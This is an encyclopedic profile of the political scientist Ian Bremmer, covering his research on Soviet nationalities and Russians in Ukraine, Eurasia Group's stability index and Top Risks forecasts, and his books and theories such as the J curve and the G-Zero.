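# Ian Bremmer: political scientist and founder of Eurasia Group and GZERO Media

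## Education and research on the Soviet Union and its successor states

Ian Bremmer, born in 1969, is an American political scientist who advises companies and investors about politics and comments on world affairs for a general audience. He founded the consultancy Eurasia Group in 1998 and the media company GZERO Media in 2017, and is president of both. According to the World Economic Forum's *Ian Bremmer*, he also writes on foreign affairs for *Time*, presents a weekly programme on American public television and has served as rapporteur of the United Nations' advisory body on AI. The Belfer Center's *Ian Bremmer* lists him as a senior fellow of that Harvard research centre. His field is political risk, the chance that political events or decisions will change the value of an investment or the conditions for doing business. For example, a government may seize a mine or stop foreigners from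 taking their money out of the country. Bremmer's definition of an emerging market rests on the same idea. According to Columbia SIPA's faculty page, *Ian Bremmer*, he defines it as a country where politics matters at least as much as economics to how markets perform.

Bremmer earned a bachelor's degree in international relations from Tulane University in New Orleans in 1989, at nineteen, then a master's (1991) and a doctorate (1994) in political science from Stanford. He began the doctorate as the Berlin Wall came down, and Bremmer (2022) recalled that nothing interested him more than the nationalities inside the Soviet Union.

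The Hoover Institution, a public policy research centre at Stanford, then made him a national fellow. He was its youngest ever, according to Columbia SIPA and TIGER 21's *Ian Bremmer*, a promotional biography. The biography gives his age as 25, which fits the dates of his birth and doctorate, but the record is harder to confirm because neither text cites Hoover for it. TIGER 21 also lists research and faculty positions at Columbia University, the EastWest Institute (a think tank) and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government. In 1997 Bremmer became a senior fellow of the World Policy Institute in New York, and he started Eurasia Group in its offices the following year.

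### Nationality as a Soviet institution

The Soviet state sorted both land and people by nationality. It divided its territory into fifteen union republics, each named after a people, and some of these contained autonomous republics, regions and districts with fewer rights. It also gave each person a nationality, which officials recorded in the internal passport, the identity document used within the country. The entry followed the parents' nationality, regardless of where the holder lived or what language they spoke. A child of a mixed marriage chose one parent's nationality at sixteen. A family could therefore live in Ukraine for three generations, consider it their only home, and still be registered as Russian.

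Bremmer's first books dealt with the Soviet system and its collapse. He and the Stanford historian Norman Naimark edited *Soviet nationalities problems* (1990), a 137-page volume published by Stanford. *Nations and politics in the Soviet successor states* (Bremmer and Taras, 1993), a much larger collection, has a chapter by a specialist on each of the fifteen countries that emerged in 1991. It also has chapters on peoples without a state of their own in the Middle Volga, the North Caucasus and Siberia, and a chronology of ethnic unrest from 1986 to 1992. The editors wanted to know what part nationalism had played in mobilising Soviet citizens and how other divisions in Soviet society affected national conflicts.

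Bremmer wrote the introduction, "Reassessing Soviet nationalities theory", which the journalist John Lloyd quoted at length in *Will the Empire ever end?* (*London Review of Books*, 1994). Bremmer wrote that Marx's scheme of historical stages had no place for nationalism as a force that could speed up or hold back progress, so the Soviet leaders who inherited the scheme expected national differences to die out. In the meantime, they had to govern people who cared about those differences. They gave every national territory the same set of institutions, including a party organisation, schools and scientific bodies, and moved money from richer areas to poorer ones. In the passage Lloyd quoted, Bremmer called the result "a massive state programme of nation-based affirmative action".

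This largely explains why the union broke up along the borders of its republics. It explains less well why the Baltic states left with little bloodshed while Tajikistan fell into civil war, since they had the same institutions. To explain such differences, Bremmer classified the national groups and the relations between them, and tried to build a general model of ethnic relations in the USSR.

Reviews were mostly favorable. Lloyd called the collection "very useful" and thought Bremmer was exactly right to write that Soviet culture "was presumed to dominate" the others, because domination was never acknowledged in official doctrine. An Italian reviewer praised the book for attempting a model and for its attention to smaller peoples, and judged that the model could explain some of what happened after 1991. The phrase about affirmative action also proved apt, as the historian Terry Martin titled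 his 2001 book on early Soviet nationality policy *The Affirmative Action Empire*.

Four years later the editors published a 743-page successor, *New States, New Politics* (Bremmer and Taras, 1997). The publisher's synopsis slightly overstates how new the book is by describing it as a fresh collection of specially commissioned studies that replaces the earlier one. John Dunlop's chapter on Russia has the same title in both books, and Jane Ormrod wrote on the North Caucasus in both. Bremmer's opening chapter did change its subject, judging by its title in the 1997 book, "Post-Soviet nationalities theory: past, present and future".

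### Russians in Ukraine: the survey of October 1992

Bremmer's edited books covered the whole Soviet Union, while his dissertation dealt with the ethnic Russians of Ukraine. *Russians in Ukraine* (Solchanyk, 1998) reports that the 1989 census counted 11.4 million of them, 22.1% of the population. Latvia, Estonia and Kazakhstan had higher proportions, but no other republic outside Russia had as many Russians, and more than two in five of Ukraine's had been born there. Before independence they were a minority only in number. Russian was the language of the Communist Party and of advancement, and in the 1990–91 school year just over half of Ukraine's schoolchildren were taught in it. When Ukraine became independent in December 1991, these Russians became a national minority in a foreign country without moving.

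Solchanyk mentions an early 1994 US intelligence estimate that included a scenario in which conflict between Ukrainians and Russians led to civil war, the break-up of Ukraine and intervention by Moscow.

Bremmer wanted to know how these Russians saw themselves and their place in the new state. He spent a year in Ukraine in 1992 and 1993 and ran a survey in three cities in early October 1992. *Europe-Asia Studies* published the results in 1994 as "The Politics of Ethnicity: Russians in the New Ukraine". Bremmer gives the same title for his dissertation, but the Stanford library catalogue lists it as "Russians in the Ukraine".

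The cities, chosen for their differences, were Lviv, Kyiv and Simferopol. Lviv, in the far west, belonged to Poland between the world wars. Its population was 79.1% Ukrainian in 1989, according to Yaroslav Hrytsak in *National Identities in Post Soviet Ukraine*. Kyiv is the capital, and Simferopol is the chief city of Crimea, the only region of Ukraine with a Russian majority (67% in 1989). Russians in Ukraine should have given much the same answers in all three cities if they formed a single community with a common outlook. If their surroundings mattered more, the answers should have differed most between Lviv and Simferopol.

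Bremmer compared the nationality people claimed with the one listed in their passports. Of those who considered themselves Russian, 47% in Lviv had "Ukrainian" in their passports, against 11% in Kyiv and 5% in Simferopol. A researcher who used passports to find Russians to interview would therefore have missed nearly half of the people in Lviv who considered themselves Russian.

Sampling error would almost never produce a gap of 42 points, even with only fifty respondents in each city. The cause is less clear. Russians in Lviv were few and probably married Ukrainians more often, and the children of such marriages could take the local majority's nationality at sixteen. Some people may also have come to identify differently while their passports stayed the same. Solchanyk notes that Soviet censuses probably overstated the number of Russians, because Russian nationality was thought to bring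 advantages, so it is odd that people in Lviv who felt Russian had the less advantageous label. The comparison does not count people with "Russian" in their passports who had come to think of themselves as Ukrainian, so it cannot be used to correct the census figure of 11.4 million.

The survey covered three cities in one month, which is enough to refute the idea of a uniform Russian minority but not to explain why Russians differed. Lviv and Simferopol differed in language, share of Russians, political status and how long Moscow had ruled them, and three cases are too few to separate the effects of these differences. The survey also left out the countryside and the industrial east. According to Solchanyk, almost 70% of Ukraine's Russians lived in Crimea and five eastern regions. Of these six areas, the survey covered only Crimea.

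Donetsk would have been a revealing fourth case. Russians made up 53.5% of the city's population in 1989 and four in five residents spoke Russian, yet it had none of Crimea's autonomy. Hrytsak found that Donetsk's supposedly pro-Russian attitudes had not led to sustained political action, and that language could not explain why. Survey answers about identity are a poor guide to what people will do about it, and this caution also applies to Bremmer's respondents.

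In October 1992, when the survey was conducted, Ukraine had been independent for ten months and its citizens still carried Soviet passports. One round of questions at that time cannot distinguish settled loyalty from shock at the loss of the Soviet Union.

### The dissertation in hindsight

Bremmer never turned his dissertation into a book. In a March 2022 video, a month into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, he said he was sick of the dissertation by the time he finished it. The video and accompanying newsletter are his fullest later account of what the research showed, and they also discuss places beyond the three cities, including Kharkiv, Dnipropetrovsk and Kazakhstan.

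According to Bremmer, identification with Russia was strong in Crimea and the south-east, where many Russians felt that they still lived in "greater Russia". It was weaker in Kyiv and almost absent in Lviv. Applying this to the war, he argues that Western governments failed to see how Russian Crimea was and that Vladimir Putin failed to see how different the rest of Ukraine was.

The broad pattern fits the contrast between Lviv and Simferopol in the 1994 article, although the article also recorded people in Lviv who called themselves Russian despite their passports. They may have felt no tie to the Russian state, as being Russian did not necessarily mean siding with Russia.

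Bremmer may be oversimplifying when he writes that the "vast majority" of the people he spoke to in Crimea wanted either to restore the Soviet Union or to join Russia. In the referendum of December 1991, 54% of those who voted in Crimea backed Ukrainian independence, the lowest share of any region but still a majority. Opinion could have changed quickly as the economy collapsed, and in January 1994 Crimeans elected as president Yuriy Meshkov, who favoured closer union with Russia. Bremmer also groups together two wishes that a person could hold separately. In a nationwide poll of 1996 that Solchanyk cites, more than half of the Russian respondents named the USSR as their fatherland.

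Bremmer's larger claim in 2022 was that he had hoped his research would help to disprove the theory of Samuel Huntington, the Harvard political scientist. Huntington argued that conflict after the Cold War would be between civilisations, which he defined largely by religion. The dates only partly support Bremmer's account. Huntington's article appeared in the summer of 1993 and his book in 1996, so the theory may have influenced how Bremmer wrote up his results, but it could hardly have influenced a survey conducted in October 1992.

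Ukraine is an awkward test case because Huntington drew the boundary between Western and Orthodox civilisation through the middle of the country, so he too would have expected a sharp difference between Lviv and Simferopol. Kazakhstan supports Bremmer's argument better. He reports that Russians in the north thought of themselves as living in Russia and Russians in the south did not, although both lived among the same Muslim people. How long they had been there, and whether they saw the land as theirs, mattered more than religion. But Bremmer has figures only for Ukraine, and for Kazakhstan he relies on what he heard on his travels. His strongest evidence against Huntington came later, from the war between Russia and Ukraine, the worst in the former Soviet Union. Huntington had thought violence between Russians and Ukrainians unlikely because both were Slavic and mostly Orthodox.

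Other scholars have used the 1994 article as one of the early studies of its subject and were still citing it in 2022. In their own work, the categories appear less distinct than they do in Bremmer's retrospective. Shulman's *Competing versus Complementary Identities* (1998) reports a 1993–94 survey, described by Paul Pirie, that let people identify as both Ukrainian and Russian. About a quarter did so, more than twice as many as the 11% who chose Russian alone. A question that allows only one answer does not record these dual identities. The passports in Lviv were an earlier hint that some people held them.

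After independence, Ukraine left nationality out of its new internal passports, so a later researcher could not have repeated Bremmer's comparison with younger people. In yearly surveys by Ukraine's Institute of Sociology, the share of people who called themselves Russian fell from 24% in 1992 to 8% in 2018, while the share who called themselves Ukrainian rose from 69% to 91%. Part of the change occurred because pollsters could not reach Crimea and the occupied parts of the east after 2014. Bremmer credits the 2022 invasion with creating a strong sense of Ukrainian nationhood, but by these figures much of the change came before the invasion.

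## Eurasia Group and the business of forecasting political risk

Bremmer started Eurasia Group alone in 1998, in a cubicle at the World Policy Institute. It first covered the former Soviet Union. The New York Sun's *Bringing Politics to Marketplace*, a profile from about 2005, reports that he put in $25,000, half of what he had in the bank, and used the rest as a down payment on a Manhattan apartment. The firm's biography of him repeats the figure, and he is probably the source of both. *Critical Thinker*, a profile by the Armenian General Benevolent Union, reports that he had already won commitments from several large companies, including Exxon and Shell, which would have made the venture less risky.

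These companies were paying for an opinion on how politics would affect their money. In *Managing Risk in an Unstable World*, Bremmer (2005) wrote that economists estimate whether a country can pay its debts, while political analysts estimate whether it will. In early 1998 Russia had low inflation and a growing economy, but its parliament meant to block budget and tax reforms and its president was too weak to impose them. Russia defaulted that August. In 2002 investors sold Brazilian bonds because they feared the left-wing candidate, Lula, while political analysts saw him as a pragmatic former union negotiator. Lula won and kept his promise to repay the debt, and the bonds recovered. These cases illustrate the service well but are poor evidence of how often it works, because Bremmer chose them afterwards and cites no dated forecast.

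By about 2005, Eurasia Group's clients included Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch, Boeing, ExxonMobil and the insurer AIG, and some paid seven-figure sums. Bremmer himself wrote in 2005 that some of the best earlier political risk analysis came from whole departments inside Shell and AIG, and the PRS Group, a research company, had sold political risk reports since 1979. Eurasia Group's *our story* therefore goes too far when it describes the company as the first firm devoted exclusively to political risk analysis and the founder of an industry. Bremmer's contribution was to turn political science into a regular service for Wall Street when money was pouring into emerging markets.

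The firm opened an office in London in 2000 and one in Washington in 2005, when it bought the assets of a smaller consultancy, Intellibridge. Tokyo followed in 2015, San Francisco and São Paulo in 2016, Singapore and Brasília in 2017, and Mexico City in 2025. As it grew, the firm began covering rich countries and set up practices in energy and technology. Bremmer is still president, Cliff Kupchan is chairman and Maziar Minovi is chief executive. Eurasia Group (2026) lists nine offices and experts in more than a hundred countries. Most of those experts are probably outside contributors, since in 2006 the firm had 80 full-time staff and a network of more than 480.

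### The stability index

Most of the firm's work goes only to clients, but outsiders can examine two of its products, a country index and the yearly Top Risks report. Bremmer created the index in 2001, and Deutsche Bank later distributed it to investors as the Deutsche Bank Eurasia Group Stability Index. It measures stability, meaning a government's capacity to carry out its policies during a shock and to avoid causing shocks of its own.

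Analysts rate each country on twenty indicators. Many of the things they assess can't be measured directly, so they use indirect measures. To judge whether courts are independent, for example, they can check whether judges earn a living wage and how often people try to kill them. Each indicator has a structural score, which is a baseline for long-term conditions, and a temporal score for the month's events. The indicators are grouped into government, society, security and the economy. The country's rating is the average of the four group scores, from 0 for a failed state to 100 for a stable democracy with strong institutions.

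India's scores for early 2005 show the arithmetic. In January they were 67 for government, 58 for society, 53 for security and 75 for the economy, an average of 63. In February government fell by three points and security by five, so the total fell by eight quarters, or two points, to 61. (In March the four printed scores average 61 again but the chart gives 62, which ordinary rounding cannot quite explain.)

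Because the index averages four groups of scores, it can hide a large change in one of them. In the October 2006 index, Herrera-Lim and Dubey reported that Thailand had dropped two points after the army overthrew its government in September. If the other three groups held steady, the government score must have fallen by about eight points. Yet Thailand still scored 61, the same as India, and stayed in the "high stability" band. The analysts' text was more useful than the score because they warned of weak coalitions and more frequent military intervention, and the army seized power again in 2014.

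The New York Sun called this Wall Street's first global political risk index, which is not literally true. The PRS Group's International Country Risk Guide has rated countries every month since 1980, combining a political score out of 100, built from twelve components, with financial and economic scores. The IMF's *Third-Party Indicators Digest* includes it among the political risk indicators that IMF staff may use. Herrera-Lim and Dubey made the narrower claim that no earlier index had compared emerging markets on both politics and economics with the specific aim of measuring their stability. This may be true, but only with all of those qualifiers. A chapter in a volume edited by Bracken, Bremmer and Gordon (2010) makes a more modest claim, that investors already had various tools with a "decidedly mixed" record but lacked a comprehensive and systematic one.

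A stability score is not itself a forecast, so testing whether it helps investors would mean checking whether low or falling scores came before defaults, seizures of property or coups, and whether bond prices had already fallen by then. Eurasia Group later moved in this direction. Its *Quantifying geopolitics* describes a research toolkit that compares political risk with asset prices in emerging markets, so that investors can estimate how much of the risk the price already reflects.

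### Top Risks and its record for 2025

Top Risks is free and is the firm's best-known work. Bremmer and Kupchan write it with help from Willis Sparks, who has contributed for twenty years. How they rank the ten entries is less clear, because the firm calls them the political risks most likely to play out over the year on its 2025 page, but the ten biggest threats in its 2026 release. These criteria differ because a likely event may do little harm. Bremmer's 2005 article suggests a way to combine them, by asking how likely a shock is, how soon it would come and how much it would matter.

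The report also lists a few red herrings, dangers that many people fear but Eurasia Group considers overrated for the year. These make the report easier to test, because a red herring is a claim that something will not happen, while a warning about a risk is not necessarily wrong if the risk does not materialise.

Eurasia Group's *Top Risks 2025* (2025) and its successor rank the risks as follows.

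| Rank | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The G-Zero wins (no country leads the world) | US political revolution (Trump removes checks on his power) |
| 2 | Rule of Don (US policy depends on one man) | Overpowered (China dominates electric technology) |
| 3 | US-China breakdown | The Donroe Doctrine (US pressure on Latin America) |
| 4 | Trumponomics (higher inflation, slower growth) | Europe under siege (weak governments in Paris, Berlin and London) |
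| 5 | Russia still rogue | Russia's second front (sabotage and drones against NATO) |
| 6 | Iran on the ropes | State capitalism with American characteristics |
| 7 | Beggar thy world (US and Chinese policies hurt other economies) | China's deflation trap |
| 8 | AI unbound | AI eats its users |
| 9 | Ungoverned spaces | Zombie USMCA (North American trade pact in limbo) |
| 10 | Mexican standoff (Mexico's disputes with the US) | The water weapon |
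| Red herrings | Trump fails; Europe breaks; the energy transition stalls | Escalating tariffs; US-China conflict; deglobalisation; spheres of influence; a flight from US assets |

At the end of 2025, Bremmer counted the top two entries as successes. International leadership had weakened further, mainly because of the United States, and power in Washington had become more centralised and more political. He conceded three errors. Ukraine got no ceasefire, Iran lost influence abroad but stayed stable at home, and the rupture between the US and China was sharp but much shorter than expected.

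The review describes these as failures on second-order effects, which is generous. GZERO Media's *Ian Bremmer's Top Risks for 2025* (2025) gives the original forecast that Trump would "likely" achieve a ceasefire that froze the front line and probably lasted through the year. Much of the entry on Russia was about what Europe and Moscow would do during that ceasefire. The third entry was entirely about the decoupling of the US and China. American tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145% in April 2025, but the two governments cut their tariffs in May.

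Bremmer may have judged his Iran forecast too harshly. The headline forecast was that the Middle East would remain combustible because Iran was so weak, and in June Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

One of the successes looks worse on closer reading. The entry on "Rule of Don" correctly predicted a purge of the civil service and a politicised Justice Department, but it also held that democracy was not under threat. A year later Bremmer and Kupchan (2026) wrote that the United States "can't be categorized as a representative democracy in 2026", and that checks on the president had been weaker than expected. These judgements can't both be good descriptions of the same presidency. If the second is right, the first was far too mild, though the second may be too strong.

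Bremmer's published summary covers five of the ten risks. It leaves out Trumponomics, which is easy to check against official statistics. The report predicted that tariffs would push up inflation, slow growth and strengthen the dollar. Tariffs rose and growth slowed somewhat. But consumer prices rose 2.7% in the year to December 2025, slightly less than the 2.9% of the year before, and the dollar fell about 9% against other major currencies.

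### The forecasts for 2026

Eurasia Group, which began with the Soviet successor states, now ranks the United States as the main source of global risk. Four of the ten risks in its 2026 report deal directly with Trump's government. The report treats the country much like an emerging market, in Bremmer's sense of the term, by advising companies to price in the danger of political investigations, lost contracts and forced sales.

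American forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, two days before publication. Eurasia Group rewrote the passage in the third entry and printed its draft of 2 January beside the new version. In the draft, the firm wrote that Washington's preferred option, if the chance arose, was a raid to bring Maduro to the United States for trial, and that he was unlikely to last the year in power. The forecast is impressively specific, although readers have only the firm's word for the draft's date.

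They did less well on Congress. They expected Republicans to lose the House in November and thought Democrats "unlikely to flip" the Senate. By spring the polls had moved. In *The US Senate is suddenly in play*, Bremmer (2026) acknowledged that the firm, like the betting markets, had seen Republicans as heavy favourites to keep the Senate. In *Democrats’ midterm sweep is a rebuke of Trump’s presidency*, Bremmer (2026) reported that Democrats had won both chambers. Another of his headlines that day was *The blue wave was even bigger than we expected*.

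The biggest omission from Eurasia Group's 2026 list is Iran, which has no entry of its own. The firm also predicted that conflicts outside the United States would recede. By April the United States was at war with Iran, and Bremmer was blaming the war for petrol at four dollars a gallon. Tellyn (2026), in *What We're Watching*, reported on 3 December that clashes between American and Iranian forces around the Strait of Hormuz were at their most intense since the summer. The list deserves some credit because its top entry warned that Washington would use military power more assertively, though especially in the Western Hemisphere.

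### Forecasts without numbers

It is impossible to tell whether the Senate forecast was bad, because "unlikely" has no fixed meaning. If it meant a 20% chance, a Democratic win should happen one time in five, and a single win proves little. If it meant 2%, the forecast was badly wrong. The report's main calls on Congress, Maduro and a Ukrainian ceasefire all use words like this instead of numbers.

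With percentages, an outsider could test whether the forecasts are calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Another common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. On the Senate, a forecast of 20% for the Democrats would score 0.64, and a forecast of 45% about 0.30. One score means little, but an average over hundreds of questions distinguishes skill from luck. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran such a test on 284 political experts and reported in 2005 that on average they did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules.

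Nobody can score Top Risks this way from its rankings, because a higher rank may reflect a more severe danger rather than a more likely one. Eurasia Group's analysts do give percentages elsewhere, and during the Brexit negotiations newspapers often quoted their odds of Britain leaving the European Union without a deal. A complete set of such figures, including those only clients saw, would be much better evidence of skill than a yearly review in which the author picks the questions.

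Deadlines also matter in forecasting. In about 2005, Bremmer told The New York Sun that an Israeli strike on Iran's nuclear facilities was increasingly likely. Israel carried out such a strike in 2025, so a client who had planned for it would have waited about twenty years. Top Risks avoids this problem by covering only one calendar year.

An older forecast failed even though it had plenty of time to come true. In January 2000, weeks after Vladimir Putin became acting president of Russia, Bremmer wrote that Putin's rise would reflect Russians' desire for a strong state and create a "framework for real market democracy". The state did become stronger, but democracy did not follow, and this was the part of the world Bremmer knew best. Investors who acted on his optimism may still have done well for some years, as the Russian economy grew by about 7% a year until 2008. By about 2005 Bremmer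 had changed his mind and was warning that Russia was becoming more opaque and dangerous, after the prosecution of the oil magnate Mikhail Khodorkovsky had shown what the strong state could do to a company.

### Access and its price

Clients also receive a weekly note from Bremmer. In a July 2017 note, he reported that Trump and Putin had held a second, undisclosed conversation at the G20 summit in Hamburg. They had talked at a dinner for the leaders, on the evening after their long official meeting. Bremmer then discussed the conversation on television. Trump called the story fake news, but the White House confirmed the conversation.

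Bremmer was not at the dinner but heard about it from people who were, and that kind of access is the advantage he sells. His 2005 article describes the same method with less senior sources, saying that analysts get most of their information from well-connected journalists, think-tank specialists and current or former mid-level officials. The Hamburg note shows that Bremmer had good sources and was willing to embarrass a president. It is evidence of his skill at reporting, but gives little evidence of whether he can predict what presidents will do next.

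Such sources have their own reasons for talking, and an analyst who will need them again has a reason to avoid criticizing them harshly. The firm also employs former politicians as advisers, including Sigmar Gabriel, a former German foreign minister, and Gerald Butts, former principal secretary to Canadian prime minister Justin Trudeau. They know how cabinets reach decisions, but they may find it hard to judge former colleagues impartially.

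Bremmer has warned executives that political analysis is more open to bias than economics, and gave the example of a Taiwan specialist with a background in security who overstates military tension. Money can also distort the work, because a consultancy has more to sell when politics looks dangerous, and Eurasia Group's Top Risks report lists ten risks even in calm years. Clients impose some discipline, since a bank that loses money on bad advice can cancel its contract. The firm says its analysis is free of political bias and the influence of private interests. Readers of Top Risks, which is free, can't easily check this because they don't know which companies and governments are paying the firm for advice on the countries it describes.

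## Books, teaching and GZERO Media

Bremmer has long wanted readers who would never pay for Eurasia Group's research. In *Devin Stewart Interviews Ian Bremmer* (2006), he recalled that he had finished his dissertation for "500 or 1,000 people in libraries". He has since written seven books for a wider public:

- *The J Curve* (2006), on why countries that open up tend to become less stable before they become more so.
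- *The Fat Tail* (2009, with Preston Keat), a guide to political risk for investors. A distribution has a fat tail when extreme events, such as defaults and revolutions, happen more often than a bell curve would suggest.
- *The End of the Free Market* (2010), on state capitalism, in which governments such as China's use state-owned companies and investment funds for political ends.
- *Every Nation for Itself* (2012), on a world without a leader, which Bremmer calls the G-Zero.
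- *Superpower* (2015), which sets out three foreign policies for the United States. Bremmer prefers the one that gives up solving other countries' problems and concentrates on rebuilding at home.
- *Us vs. Them* (2018), on how people who lost out from globalisation came to support populists and border walls.
- *The Power of Crisis* (2022), on whether pandemics, climate change and new technology could push governments to cooperate.

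### The J curve

The J curve plots a country's stability against its openness. Openness, on the horizontal axis, is how freely people, goods, money and information move within the country and across its borders. Stability, on the vertical axis, is a government's capacity to withstand shocks and avoid causing them, much as in Eurasia Group's index. North Korea and Cuba are at the left tip, stable because they are closed. The line then dips before rising to a much higher right tip, where the United States and Japan are stable because they are open.

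A closed state's stability depends on a leader who controls what people can learn and whom they can organise with, while an open state's depends on courts, elections and other institutions that outlast any leader. Stability dips in between because opening weakens the leader quickly, but institutions take years to build. A government in trouble can restore order faster by declaring martial law than by creating independent courts, so the left side of the curve is steeper and rulers are tempted to climb back up it.

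In *The J Curve*, a 2006 talk at New York's Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, Bremmer added that the whole curve rises and falls with a country's wealth. If North Korea struck oil, it would become more stable at every level of openness. If the oil price fell to $15 a barrel, Saudi Arabia would become less stable. On sanctions, he argued that Kim Jong-il, then North Korea's ruler, needed isolation to stay in power, so a US government that wanted him gone would do better to open an embassy and encourage trade.

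Russia moved down the left side of the curve, then back up the same side. The Soviet Union of the early 1980s was closed and stable. Mikhail Gorbachev relaxed censorship and allowed contested elections, and by the end of 1991 the state had collapsed. Russia spent the 1990s near the bottom, fighting a war in Chechnya and defaulting on its debt in 1998. Putin then appointed regional governors instead of letting voters elect them, and brought television and much of the oil industry under the Kremlin's control. These steps made Russia more closed and more stable, while oil rose from under $20 a barrel to more than $60 and lifted the whole curve. South Africa, another of Bremmer's cases, kept opening after apartheid and reached the curve's right side.

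The theory fits Russia partly because a country can move along the curve and the curve itself can shift. If Russia closes further and becomes more stable, it has climbed the curve, but if it becomes less stable, sanctions or cheap oil have lowered the curve. Bremmer also said in the talk that a country can sit near the dip for years until a shock exposes it, as happened in Ukraine. But if an analyst can locate a country on the curve only by watching it handle a shock, the analyst can't use that position to predict how the country will cope.

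A fair test of Bremmer's curve would measure countries' openness and wealth, then count the coups, civil wars and state collapses that followed. It would count against the curve if half-open countries suffered no more of these than closed countries of similar wealth, or if closed countries usually opened without becoming less stable. Political scientists have run a similar test with democracy in place of openness. Håvard Hegre and colleagues found in 2001 that regimes between autocracy and democracy were the most prone to civil war. But in 2008 James Vreeland pointed out that the democracy scores behind such findings partly recorded political violence, and the pattern disappeared when he removed those components. This research therefore supports Bremmer less than it first seems to.

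In the 2006 talk, Bremmer also said he expected Putin to hand over the presidency in 2008 to a weak and little-known loyalist rather than to Dmitry Medvedev, and thought that having two centres of power would cause trouble in 2009 or 2010. Putin chose Medvedev, and the arrangement held even though the Russian economy shrank by almost 8% in 2009. In January 2011 Bremmer told Krastev, a Radio Free Europe correspondent, that Russia had a "very stable, coordinated leadership".

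He thought the Chinese Communist Party would probably fail to offset the effects of opening with economic growth, and that political instability would "grow dramatically" if growth fell from 11% to 4%. Growth was below 4% in 2020 and 2022. Protests in November 2022 helped end the government's pandemic restrictions, but the party kept control. By then Xi Jinping had made China more closed, which adds stability according to Bremmer's curve. So he probably misjudged China's direction more than the shape of the curve.

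Reviewers mostly accepted that opening a closed country is dangerous but disagreed about whether a graph was needed to show it. Skidelsky (2006), in *Coping with closed regimes*, called the theory true but banal, since even George W. Bush's most hawkish advisers had not expected a seamless transition in Iraq. He argued that policymakers need to know how far stability will fall, while the curve gives only the direction. He also thought "openness" was too vague to plot, and that Bremmer had ignored many freedoms Russians then had by putting Russia next to Saudi Arabia. But he found the case against isolating dictators interesting.

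The National Interest's *Some Unconventional Wisdom* (2006) was more favourable and recommended the curve as a tool for judging foreign policy, though it noted that social scientists had used J curves before. Carnegie Council's *The J Curve* (2006) praised Bremmer for making political risk understandable to non-experts but said the book's subtitle misleadingly promises to explain why nations rise and fall. Neither review was fully independent, as Bremmer was a contributing editor of *The National Interest* and has been a trustee of the Carnegie Council.

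Bremmer has since revised the theory. In 2006 he thought that communications technology was steadily increasing the pressure on closed states, although he noted how well China censored the internet. Axios' *How tech fuels authoritarians* (2018) reports that he changed his mind because of Syria, where Russia had sent a few hundred programmers to help the Syrian army monitor messages and social media and identify the government's opponents.

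In *Can democracy survive AI?* (2025), Bremmer expects AI to flatten the J curve into a shallow U at first, as both very closed and very open societies become more fragile. Later, if a few governments or companies control the best models, the curve could flip so that closed countries are the most stable. He thinks open-source models, which anyone can run and modify, could prevent this.

If technology can reverse the J curve, the curve describes one period rather than a general law, and the theory becomes harder to refute. The new forecast is also disputed. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), argues that AI's effects depend on a country's institutions, its civil society and how it adopts the technology, and that autocracies face disruption too.

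### G-Zero

The name G-Zero plays on the G7, a club of rich democracies, and the G20, which adds China, India, Brazil and others. Eurasia Group's *Top Risks for 2011* (2011), which Bremmer wrote with David Gordon, then the firm's head of research, ranked the G-Zero as the year's greatest risk. They defined it as a world order in which no country or bloc has the political and economic leverage to drive an international agenda. In their view, the United States could no longer afford to be the main provider of public goods such as safe sea lanes, which benefit every country whether or not it helps pay for them, and the rising powers were too busy at home to take over.

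Bremmer gave a fuller explanation in a 2012 talk, Bremmer and Myers's *Every Nation for Itself*. He said that more governments now had to agree before anything happened, and that the newcomers were poor and so wanted different things on trade and the environment. China, the largest of them, is an authoritarian state with a state-capitalist economy. Many Americans no longer believed they gained from leading the world. America's allies were distracted, Europe by the euro crisis and Japan by a turnover of 17 prime ministers in 22 years. The rising powers had little experience of running anything global. The 2008 financial crisis was the immediate trigger.

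In such a world, Bremmer advised investors to look for resilience as well as growth. He expected the winners to be "pivot states", which can build profitable ties with several powers without depending on any one of them. His examples included Turkey, Indonesia and Canada, but he thought Ukraine pivoted badly. He expected the losers to be "shadow states", which depend on a single large neighbour, as Mexico depends on the United States. He predicted that the United States would do well at first because nervous investors would keep buying its bonds, but that easy borrowing would let it put off dealing with its deficit, a problem he called the safe-haven curse.

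Russia's invasions of Ukraine in 2014 and 2022 support Bremmer's view. Turkey has pivoted skilfully, buying air defences from Russia while selling drones to Ukraine, but its inflation passed 85% in 2022, so an investor who relied on the label could still have lost a lot of money. The contrast between Canada and Mexico looks weakest, because in 2024 about three-quarters of Canada's goods exports still went to the United States, compared with a little over four-fifths of Mexico's.

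Bremmer also wanted governments to stop holding global summits, which he thought would achieve nothing on climate or trade, and to work in smaller groups of like-minded countries. Three years later nearly every country adopted the Paris climate agreement, although each sets its own target and the United States has withdrawn twice. His model for trade was the Trans-Pacific Partnership. The United States left it in 2017 and the other eleven members went ahead without it. This supports his account of the problem better than his solution, because he had wanted the United States to lead the small groups.

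The war in Ukraine is harder to reconcile with Bremmer's idea of a world with no leader. In 2011 he told Krastev that Russia no longer had to worry about NATO enlargement, but NATO has admitted four countries since then. In 2022 the United States led a large coalition that armed Ukraine and imposed sanctions on Russia. Bremmer could reply that India, Brazil and most of Africa stayed out, so the leadership was Western rather than global.

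Reviewers broadly agreed with his description of the world. Stewart (2012), in *Every Nation For Itself*, admired the book but said its thesis reflected a growing consensus. Richard Haass, then president of the Council on Foreign Relations, had already written about a "non-polar" world, and Joseph Nye of Harvard about the spread of power. Moles, in *Book Review*, for the Australian Army's research centre, thought that Bremmer had a romantic view of American leadership and might have cause and effect backwards. Problems such as climate change may be impossible for any single country to lead on, in which case they cause the lack of leadership rather than result from it. Moles also complained that the book is almost entirely about Western decline and China's rise, though it claims not to be.

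The world was described as entering the G-Zero in 2011. Bremmer told his audience in 2012 that it was a temporary vacuum and could not last, but Eurasia Group's *Top Risks 2016* (2016) declared it "now fully upon us", and it topped the annual list again in 2025. Because the forecast has no end date, almost no event could disprove it, so the label works better as a description than as a prediction.

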